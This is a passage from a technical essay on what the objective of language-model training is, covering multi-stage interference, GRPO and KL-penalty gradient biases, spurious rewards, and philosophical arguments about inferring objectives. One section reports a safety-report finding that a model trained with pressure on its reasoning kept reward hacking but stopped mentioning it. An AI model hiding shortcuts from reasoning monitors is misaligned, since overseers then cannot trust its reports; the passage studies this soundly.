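Several of these stages use the same kind of formula. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objectives of pretraining and fine-tuning as the same sum of log probabilities, averaged over different data. Because the data differ, the objectives are different functions of the parameters, and lowering one can raise the other. Super's score on a test with million-token documents fell from 79.9 to 33.5 during the software-engineering stage, which used shorter contexts. The team then added the recovery stage, which raised the score to 81.0.

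Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, measured this kind of interference in a smaller model that they trained on four tasks in a row. The scores after each stage were:

| After training on | Math | Search | Online retail | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
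| Online retail | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Each task's score peaked right after the stage that trained on it. Retail training erased nearly all the earlier gains in math and search, and the last stage restored some of them without training on either task. Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which each task alone would move the parameters and found them only partly aligned. They tested only one order of tasks.

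To recover lost skills, developers often finish with distillation. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training on different objectives in sequence can erode earlier abilities, so its last stage uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. NVIDIA made Super's specialist teachers by further training copies of its reinforcement-learning checkpoint on areas such as reasoning, agent tasks and video. For some prompts, the teacher was a frozen copy of Super itself. Nobody could have written down the exact loss for this stage at the start of the run, because it depends on networks from earlier stages.

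A one-parameter example shows why a run like this is hard to describe with a single objective. Suppose two stages have the losses ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 4)². If training reaches 2 in the first stage and then covers a quarter of the distance to 4, it ends at 2.5. If the stages are reversed, it ends at 3.5. Each end point minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with a weight of three quarters on the earlier stage's loss and one quarter on the later one's. But those weights come from the order and length of the stages, and neither stage uses that sum as its loss. Starting from 0, the second run also rises to 4 and then turns back, which gradient flow on a fixed function of w can't do.

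A multi-stage run therefore has no objective if an objective must be one function that training descends from start to finish. A sequence of objectives describes the updates better, though some stages, such as self-play, may lack a fixed objective. The developers had a single aim, a model that is good at everything on their list, and it explains why NVIDIA added the recovery stage. But they pursued that aim by choosing the stages rather than through a function that any update computed.

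Developers sometimes divide training into stages for practical reasons rather than to change its aim. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training the previous model on many kinds of checkable tasks at once, partly to keep it from getting worse at any of them. The team moved long software-engineering tasks to a separate stage because attempts at them took much longer to generate and would have held up the rest. *Rufus-Air* orders its stages partly by how easily a model can exploit the reward, and leaves training on human preferences until last.

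## Stated objective and actual update in language-model reinforcement learning

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually state the objective in one line:

J(π) = (average reward of answers from π) − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the current model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a question, and π_ref is a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from π, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. When the reward comes from a learned reward model, the penalty keeps π near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

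The best possible π has a simple form, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward. The reason is that J equals a constant minus β KL(π, π*), so it is highest when π = π*. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 20% of the time, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 0.5. The weights are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the optimal model is right 64.9% of the time. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. An optimal model keeps giving some wrong answers because the penalty makes it too costly to stop.

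Developers often set β to zero when a program checks the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do so in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model moves from where it started. The objective is then just the expected reward, and every model that always answers correctly scores equally well on it.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) lets developers make several updates on each batch of answers. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer did than expected. PPO raises the sum over tokens of

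min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Take ε = 0.2. If A is positive, the update raises the token's probability until ρ reaches 1.2, and then the expression is flat and its gradient is zero. If A is negative, the update lowers the probability until ρ reaches 0.8. This is a surrogate objective that changes with every batch. At ρ = 1 its gradient is an ordinary policy-gradient estimate, but later updates on the same batch can depart from it.

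PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to each question and uses

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

for every token of an answer. This is the same rescaling that cancelled the consistency bonus in the story-judging experiment by Raychev and colleagues. GRPO also divides each answer's total by its number of tokens.

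An update can depart from the stated objective because of a coding error, an estimator bias or an implicit bias. With a coding error, the program does something its developers did not intend, and fixing the code removes the discrepancy. With an estimator bias, the program works as designed, but its average update differs from the gradient of the objective even with unlimited samples. An implicit bias can remain even when the code is correct and the gradients are exact, because several solutions score equally well on the objective.

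### Dividing by length and by standard deviation

Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. After GRPO divides by length, each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. The update therefore favors longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among right ones, although the reward doesn't depend on length.

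Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by answer length too, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where every text fills a context of the same length, so dividing only rescales the loss by a constant. The division is a coding error in these PPO libraries. GRPO's published formula includes it, so the code follows the formula, but the formula itself differs from expected reward.

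Dividing by length can also leave the update without a potential, meaning that it isn't the gradient of any function. Suppose one parameter sets the probability p of a right answer, and another sets the length of both right and wrong answers. Let h be the average of 1/length. If the update subtracts the mean reward and then divides by length, the average update to the probability parameter is proportional to h times the slope of p. The average update to the length parameter is zero, because the push toward shorter right answers cancels the push toward longer wrong ones. The length parameter affects the probability parameter's update through h, but not the reverse, so the symmetry test fails. The average update still increases p. If the model can set the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, the pushes don't cancel, and right answers get shorter while wrong ones get longer.

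Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions, using GRPO and a version without either division, which they call Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, and wrong answers on test questions were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. Some researchers had taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but part of the growth may come from a division in the update. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account with a different training method. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training only on right ones.

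The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In a very large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. Leaving out the division by length, GRPO's average update for the question is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). The average update therefore does have a potential, but a different one from expected reward. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to this function, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.64, while both add 0.1 to the expected reward.

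The reweighting can be mild in practice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 questions of realistic difficulty, with one parameter per question and groups of eight. Questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

### A correct penalty with the wrong gradient

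Training code can't sum over all possible answers to compute the KL divergence, so it estimates the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate for a sampled answer y is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average equals the true divergence. Many programmers put an estimate like this into the loss and let software differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that this generally gives the wrong gradient. The parameters affect the divergence by changing both the value for each answer and which answers the model samples, but differentiating the estimate captures only the effect on the values.

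Take a question with two answers. The reference gives the first a probability of 0.2, and the current model gives it 0.6. Let the model's only parameter be the log-odds of the first answer. The true divergence is 0.382 and its true gradient is 0.430. Three estimates that programmers use give these averages:

| Estimate for a sampled answer | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | 0.382 | 0 |
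| log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| ½ (log(π/π_ref))² | 0.458 | 0.430 |

For the first estimate, the gradient is 0.4 when the model samples the first answer and −0.6 when it samples the second. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the penalty only adds noise. A developer who plotted the estimate during training would see the correct divergence and have no sign that the penalty wasn't working. The last estimate gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong.

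GRPO uses the middle estimate. The average gradient of this estimate is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the current model's. The correct and reversed gradients are similar in the example, but they differ more as the current model moves away from the reference model. If the current model gave the first answer a probability of 0.99, the correct gradient would be 0.059 and the reversed one 0.79.

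Tang and Munos found little difference between the reversed and correct gradients when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, because the model stayed close to the reference model. When they trained the same kind of model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, the correct gradient reduced the divergence but the reversed one barely did. Some code also treats each token's penalty separately, ignoring how an early token affects the penalty on later ones. Accounting for this effect reduced the divergence faster.

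Tang and Munos call the reversed penalty a bug but note that other researchers treat it as a design choice. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find it unclear whether GRPO's designers intended it. Without knowing their intent, we can't say whether the code contains an error, but its average update is biased relative to the formula at the start of this section.

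### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun work out which models GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping and the division by length. At such a model, every answer with a positive probability satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the answer's expected advantage compared with that of a typical answer from the same model. The stated objective multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward, while GRPO multiplies it by this fraction.

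In the earlier example, where the reference model was right 20% of the time and β was 0.5, the chance of a right answer ends up as follows:

| | Right answer earns 1 | Right answer earns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum of the stated objective | 64.9% | 23.4% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Under the stated objective, the policy should move less from the reference when the reward is smaller. GRPO divides out the size of the reward, so only the ranking of the two answers matters. Group size also changes the end point here by more than 20 percentage points, although it might seem to affect only the precision of the advantage estimate.

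For very large groups, the model in the last row maximizes

2 arcsin(√p) − β KL(π_ref, π)

The stated objective for the same question is p − β KL(π, π_ref). Here one can write down the objective GRPO actually optimizes, and it differs from the stated one in both terms. Removing the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty's gradient would give an objective very close to the stated one.

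### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They used GRPO and then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
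| The most common of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin flip is the hardest case to explain by the stated objective. Every model has an expected reward of one half, so the objective is constant and its gradient is zero everywhere. If training still moves the model in a consistent direction, the cause must be in the update rule.

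Shao and colleagues attribute the movement to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.1 reaches its upper limit at 0.12. Above that limit, only updates that lower the probability take effect, so random rewards push it down on average. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.72, where only updates that raise the probability take effect. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards average out.

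In this model, one such tendency was writing Python code to work through a problem, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, raising that share to 100% would have added only about 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

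The gains depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every non-random reward, and less consistently with the random one. OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

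This pattern fits the suspicion that Qwen had seen the older test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a study in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. Another group argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal, and reports that random rewards also improved some non-Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. The studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

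The starting score also makes the 21.4-point gain hard to interpret. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with supposedly better reasoning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a simple standard prompt, such as one with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on the same benchmark with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template, a difference of 18.4 points without any training. Much of the 21.4-point gain could therefore come from the model answering in a format that suits it. The result would then be weak evidence about reasoning, but the stated objective still couldn't explain the change.

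### Solutions close to the starting model

When β is zero, many models earn the maximum reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find one of these models with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on given answers can end up arbitrarily far from it.

Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer C 60%. The closest model that is always right keeps A and B in their original proportions, 75% and 25%, and has a divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. The penalized optimum approaches this model as β goes to zero. Fine-tuning on examples that always give B produces a model that always answers B, with a divergence of 2.30. Both models earn a reward of 1 on every answer.

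Exact gradient ascent on expected reward does not always find the closest model. If each answer has its own adjustable score, ascent with very small steps raises the probability of A faster than that of B, because the model already gives A more often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it gives A 95% of the time and the divergence is 1.02, while the smallest divergence possible at that accuracy is 0.86. The bias toward nearby solutions is a tendency here, and it depends on the parameterization, as implicit biases do in linear models.

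Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on language models and robot-control models. When both performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Models forgot more the further they diverged from the starting model, as measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that attributes the protection to training on the model's own answers.

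A developer who removes the KL penalty therefore doesn't remove all the pull toward the starting model.

### Training on the written reasoning

The objective can also change when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of such training from a small run that was not part of any production model. The estimate concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to the reward instead of doing the task properly.

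During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of shortcuts it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

If mentioning a shortcut lowers the model's score, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, which may be easier to learn than solving the task properly. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run, though this is only one pair of runs. A developer who judged the first run by the model's reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking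 was becoming rarer.

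## How far a training run's path fixes its objective

Suppose someone has a record of a model's parameters after every step of a training run, but neither the code nor the formula for the loss. An argument that they could never work out the objective of training has three premises:

1. The only evidence about what a run aims at is the path that its parameters take.
2. Many functions fall along any given path.
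3. If several functions fall along the path, nothing about the path favors one of them as the objective.

It follows that the path doesn't fix an objective.

The toy run from 0 toward the minimum of ½(w − 3)² confirms the second premise. Its first two steps move w to 0.3 and then to 0.57. Both ½(w − 10)² and −w also decrease at each of these steps, even though −w has no minimum.

The third premise looks weaker, because the sizes of the steps are evidence too. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on −w would move w by 0.1 every time, but the recorded steps shrink from 0.3 to 0.27 and so on, as they would with the squared error. However, this comparison assumes a particular way of measuring the distance between parameter settings, and a different one makes the same steps fit −w.

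### Steepest descent on any function that falls

The direction of steepest descent lowers a function most per unit of distance. A metric defines that distance using a symmetric matrix M, which may vary from point to point. The squared length of a small step d is dᵀMd, which must be positive unless d is zero. Steepest descent on L then moves along −M⁻¹∇L. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, M is the identity matrix and the direction is −∇L.

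Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that any update that lowers a loss is steepest descent on that loss under some metric, as long as the steps are small enough. Let g be the update and y the negative gradient of the loss at the same point. A small step along g lowers the loss if y·g is positive. Their metric is

M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + the sum of uuᵀ over a set of vectors u

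where the vectors u span all the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying M by g makes every u term vanish and leaves y. So Mg = y, which means that g = M⁻¹y, the direction of steepest descent.

Take two parameters and the update (1, 0), which raises the first parameter and leaves the second alone. One loss has the negative gradient (1, 1), so raising either parameter lowers it. Another has the negative gradient (1, −1), so it falls when the second parameter goes down. With u = (0, 1), the construction gives:

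| Negative gradient | Metric | Squared length of a step (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) | (a + b)² + b² |
| (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) | (a − b)² + b² |

In each row, multiplying the metric by (1, 0) gives the negative gradient, so (1, 0) is the direction of steepest descent. Steepest descent therefore leaves the second parameter unchanged in both rows, even though the two losses fall in opposite directions along it. Under the first metric, the step (1, 1) lowers the first loss by 2 but has a length of about 2.24, so it lowers the loss by about 0.89 per unit of distance, compared with 1 for the step (1, 0).

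The construction works for any loss whose negative gradient is less than 90 degrees from the update, which is true of half of all possible gradient directions. Each of those losses also has infinitely many suitable metrics. In the example, using u = (0, 2) changes the bottom right entry from 2 to 5.

Shoji and colleagues extend the result to random updates that lower the loss on average. If the loss sometimes rises but is lower after a fixed stretch of time, they replace it with its average over that stretch. They apply the method to feedback alignment, a training rule that sends errors backward through fixed random weights and so doesn't follow the gradient. They compute a metric that relates its updates to those of ordinary gradient descent. They conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a loss overall is steepest descent on some suitable loss, and they see their findings as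 support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. But the same construction turns an update into steepest descent on every other function it lowers, so it isn't evidence that any one of them is the objective.

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) had already proved a general version for processes that move smoothly, in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. If a continuously differentiable function falls wherever the process is moving, then some metric makes the process steepest descent on that function everywhere except where the process is at rest. In the toy example, gradient flow obeys dw/dt = 3 − w. For w below 3, this is steepest descent on −w under the metric 1/(3 − w). Under this metric, the same change in w is a longer distance when w is closer to 3, so the parameter slows down even though −w has the same slope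 everywhere.

The theorem requires a function that decreases along the path, so it doesn't cover the xy game, where the two players circle forever. It covers temporal-difference learning on the three-state cycle, which is therefore steepest descent on two functions that rank its estimates differently, even though it moves away from the correct values. The theorem's exception for resting points can be unavoidable. Bárta proves in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that if paths spiral in to a resting point, as they do in the three-state cycle, generally no metric works at the point itself, whichever twice-differentiable Lyapunov function one picks. This hardly weakens the argument, since the exception affects only the point where training would stop.

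### What the code adds

Anyone who has the code can reject the first premise. A path contains one parameter setting per step, but the code determines the update at every setting, including those the run never reached. If the toy code starts at w = 5, it moves w down toward 3. Both −w and ½(w − 10)² increase along that path, so no metric can make the path steepest descent on either function.

The metric matters as much as the code in identifying a run's objective. Suppose a run changes only w₁ while w₂ stays at 0. The functions L, L + 100w₂² and L − 100w₂² have the same gradient everywhere on that path, so even someone who knows the metric can't use the path to choose between them. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that if the metric is fixed and the update is known at every point in parameter space, a potential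 function, if one exists, is unique up to an added constant. This is because two functions with the same gradient everywhere have a difference whose gradient is zero, so the difference is constant.

Without a fixed metric, the complete update rule still leaves a lot open. Take again the rule dx/dt = x − x³, whose paths end at −1 or 1. It is steepest descent on a different function under each of these metrics:

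| Metric | Value at −1 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary distance) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| eˣ | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| e⁻ˣ | −0.44 | −0.15 |

Each function is 0 at x = 0. Every path is the same in all three cases, but 1 is better than −1 under one function, worse under another and equally good under the third. The underdetermination argument therefore still holds, but only in the narrower form that the update rule doesn't fix an objective until the metric is fixed.

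### Grounds for choosing a metric

Surace and colleagues raise this problem for theories on which the brain learns by gradient descent on some cost. They imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route up a mountain by drawing it perpendicular to the contour lines on a map. The map has been sheared, which distorts its distances and makes the route wrong. The correct distances for a mountain are the ones on the ground, but it is unclear what they would be for the properties of a synapse. A metric, which defines these distances, consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions for n parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion parameters. Surace and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice of metric with biological principles, such as the energy needed to change each property.

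Using the training code to choose a metric, and then using that metric to find the objective, is circular. Plain gradient descent subtracts from each parameter the same multiple of its derivative, so its step is steepest descent on the computed loss if distance is the ordinary distance between the stored numbers. But this derives the metric by assuming that the step descends the computed loss, and someone who proposed another function could derive another metric in the same way.

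There is an independent reason to use the Fisher information metric. It measures distance by how much a change in the parameters alters the probabilities a model assigns, so the distances don't depend on how the programmer stores the parameters. Surace and colleagues note that it is the only metric, up to scale, with a certain natural statistical property. But under this metric, plain gradient descent on cross-entropy generally isn't steepest descent on cross-entropy. A developer who took the metric as the true measure of distance would have to look for another objective for which these updates are steepest descent, and there might not be one.

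### Inferring rewards from behavior

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a similar problem when they try to infer from an agent's behavior what reward it maximizes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies as a key issue that many rewards can make the same behavior optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behavior optimal.

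*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the reward function is changed to add 9 for entering a certain room, subtract 1 for each further step spent there, and subtract 10 for leaving. An agent that enters and leaves on the next step gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it stays forever, it loses 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which also adds up to 9. The change affects no decision about whether to enter or when to leave, so someone who knew what the agent would do in every situation still couldn't detect it.

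They also find that an optimal agent's recorded behavior, like a training path, shows its choices only in the states it visits. Rewards in other states can vary widely, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting. An agent that occasionally tries every action eventually reveals its choices in every state it can reach, which is more like knowing the update rule. Observing agents in several environments can reduce the ambiguity further.

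In one respect, an objective is easier to infer from training updates than from optimal choices. An optimal choice shows only which action is best, but if the metric is known, an update shows the function's slope in every direction, leaving only a constant undetermined.

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is any procedure for turning rewards into behavior. With a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behavior. For example, a person who competently pursues a reward acts the same as someone who has the opposite reward and always does the worst thing for it. Watching the person in more environments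 can't settle which description is right.

The metric in a training run is like the planner, but less flexible. Steepest descent lowers its function under every metric, so a falling computed loss rules out its negative as the objective. Even this assumes that training succeeds at its objective, which the path can't confirm. The same path also fits a process whose objective is a high loss and which fails as badly as possible.

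### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle about the meaning of "plus" has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has only added small numbers and, when asked for 68 + 57, answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's previous sums fit both meanings, so the skeptic asks what makes 125 the answer that agrees with what the person meant.

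The sums the person has already done correspond to the path of a training run. A natural reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, just as the code determines the update at parameter settings the run never reached. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. The skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers so large that the person has no disposition to add them.

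A computer's dispositions are also finite, because it can store only finitely many values. Suppose it could store only multiples of 0.1, and consider the smooth staircase

s(w) = 10w − sin(20πw)/(2π)

A smooth function can rise by 1 between each value the computer can store and the next, yet be flat at the stored values. Adding such a function to ½(w − 3)² leaves the gradient unchanged at every stored value, so gradient descent still heads for 3. If the added function is 0 at w = 0 and there are 30 steps from 0 to 3, the sum is 30 at 3 and only 4.5 at 0. So even the complete update rule and a fixed metric don't logically exclude every rival objective. Printing the computed loss would distinguish this rival from the original, but the updates use only the gradient.

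### Simplicity

The obvious reason to reject the staircase as an objective is that it is needlessly complicated. One can also compare how much each function requires the metric to distort distances. Shoji and colleagues measure this by the condition number, which is 1 for ordinary distance and grows as the metric stretches some directions more than others. If the update and the negative gradient are 45 degrees apart, as in the example with the step (1, 0), the lowest possible condition number is about 5.8, and at 89 degrees it is about 13,000. Preferring the least distortion therefore favors a function whose negative gradient points the same way as the update.

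But the amount of distortion depends on the coordinates. If a programmer stores w₂ as 3v, ordinary distance in w₁ and v has a condition number of 9 when written in terms of w₁ and w₂.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring simplicity more generally, by the length of the shortest program that describes something, doesn't solve their problem either. A reward of zero, combined with a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward, is among the simplest explanations of any behavior. The opposite-reward explanation is about as simple as the original. They add that the measure depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation has a very short description.

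Applied to training, the zero-reward explanation is that the code performs its updates and has no objective. This description is no longer than the code itself. So if training has an objective, simplicity is a good reason to prefer the squared error to the staircase, but it can't show that training has one. Kripke also rejects simplicity as an answer to the skeptic.

### Interventions on the process

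We can learn more by changing the code and rerunning it than by just watching it run. If a programmer changes the target in the toy loss from 3 to 7, w moves toward 7. Someone who thought the objective was −w would have had no reason to expect that.

An intervention can even measure the metric, if the program has separate parts for the loss and the optimizer. The earlier update (1, 0) fitted two losses under two metrics. To find out which metric applies, an experimenter can keep the optimizer and replace the loss with a test loss, −w₂, whose negative gradient is (0, 1). The update becomes (−1, 1) under the first metric and (1, 1) under the second, so the result identifies the metric. Multiplying that metric by (1, 0) then recovers the gradient of the original loss. With Adam, the test has to use the running averages from the original run, because the test loss would soon change them.

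Swapping in a test loss is the best available answer to the underdetermination argument, and it is harder to do in brains. But the result depends on how the programmer divided the code. In plain gradient descent, weight decay can be a term in the loss or a setting in the optimizer. Replacing the loss removes the decay from the first program but leaves it in the second. The test would therefore count weight decay as part of the objective in one program and part of the means in the other, although with the original loss both programs always produce the same network from the same start and data. Interventions can establish what each update depends on, but not which of those things belong to the objective.

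### The designers' intentions

People design training runs, so perhaps their intentions determine the objective. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reports a related argument of Kripke's about machines. Any real calculator eventually breaks down, so its outputs never match multiplication for all numbers. Saying that it multiplies but sometimes malfunctions presupposes a program that it is supposed to carry out. The designers' intentions supply that program, so an identical object that fell from the sky would have none. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes the argument, replying that the standard account of physical computation can say which function a machine computes without circularity.

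Intentions do explain why we count some features of training code as errors. The story-judging code that canceled its own consistency bonus was defective because Raychev and colleagues meant the bonus to have an effect. Developers may intend several things at once, though, such as a low cross-entropy and a helpful assistant, and they probably intend nothing about the metric. The skeptic can question intentions too, since what a developer meant by "minimize cross-entropy" is as open to quus-like readings as what someone means by "plus". But that problem affects all thought and language, so it gives no special reason to doubt claims about training.

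A more practical limitation comes from the word "function", which, according to Burgess, can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. A natural heart pumps blood, but if it is only a product of evolution, nobody intended it to. Intentions determine what a training run is for but not what it does, as the consistency bonus shows.

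## Computed loss or implicit bias as the goal of training

Philosophers of biology have long debated a similar question about living things. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Their work suggests tests for whether something is the objective of a process:

- It causes the updates. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there, an analysis that the course page *Functional explanation* sets out. By analogy, an objective has to help explain why the updates are what they are.
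- Changing it redirects the process. This test comes from experiments such as replacing the target 3 with 7 in the toy loss, and has no obvious source in the philosophy of function.
- The process corrects departures from it. Ernest Nagel and others took this to be a hallmark of goal-directed behavior.
- Falling short of it counts as failure. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it can't open any. Neander (1991) also argues that biology needs a notion of function that sets a standard.

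The main candidates for the objective of training do unequally well:

| | Causes the updates | Changing it redirects training | Training corrects departures | Missing it counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, except between ties | Usually |
| Modified loss | No, it summarizes them | Yes, through the learning rate | Yes, approximately | No |
| Sharpness limit | Indirectly | Yes, through the learning rate | Only from above | No |
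| Entropy term | No, the noise does | Yes, through learning rate and batch size | Only across many runs | Rarely |

The code differentiates the computed loss for every update. If someone resets w from 2.9 to 1 in the toy run, gradient descent moves it back toward 3. Developers consider a run a failure if its loss shoots up, although those who stop a run early knowingly accept a higher training loss than they could have reached.

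No update computes the modified loss, but it can predict where training returns after a disturbance better than the computed loss can. In the earlier case with two training examples, SGD returns to an average closer to the minimum of the modified loss than to the minimum of the computed loss. Halving the learning rate moves the modified minimum from about 3.533 to about 3.518. Still, a developer who found w exactly at the minimum of the computed loss wouldn't think the run had failed.

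The entropy term describes how widely runs spread. If a thousand toy runs all start at w = 3, noise soon spreads them out. Developers usually treat this spread as a nuisance. Only someone who wants samples from a posterior, as Mandt and colleagues did, would call too little spread a failure.

Noise can also leave more runs in some regions than others because runs escape noisy regions sooner. The philosopher Garson discusses a similar case of rocks on a beach, where the soft ones erode and the hard ones remain. Nobody would say that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion.

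### A limit that nobody wrote down

The sharpness limit is the hardest case because feedback maintains it. In the earlier toy loss ½yx² − y, where the limit on y is 20, a run that starts at y = 22 and x = 0.1 brings y below 20 within about 20 steps. Sharpness also affects the updates through the gradients that the code computes on either side of the valley.

The feedback works in only one direction, though. If y starts at 15, it rises because a higher y lowers the loss, not because anything pulls it toward 20. The limit is more like a constraint than a goal, and a run whose sharpness never came near it wouldn't have failed at anything.

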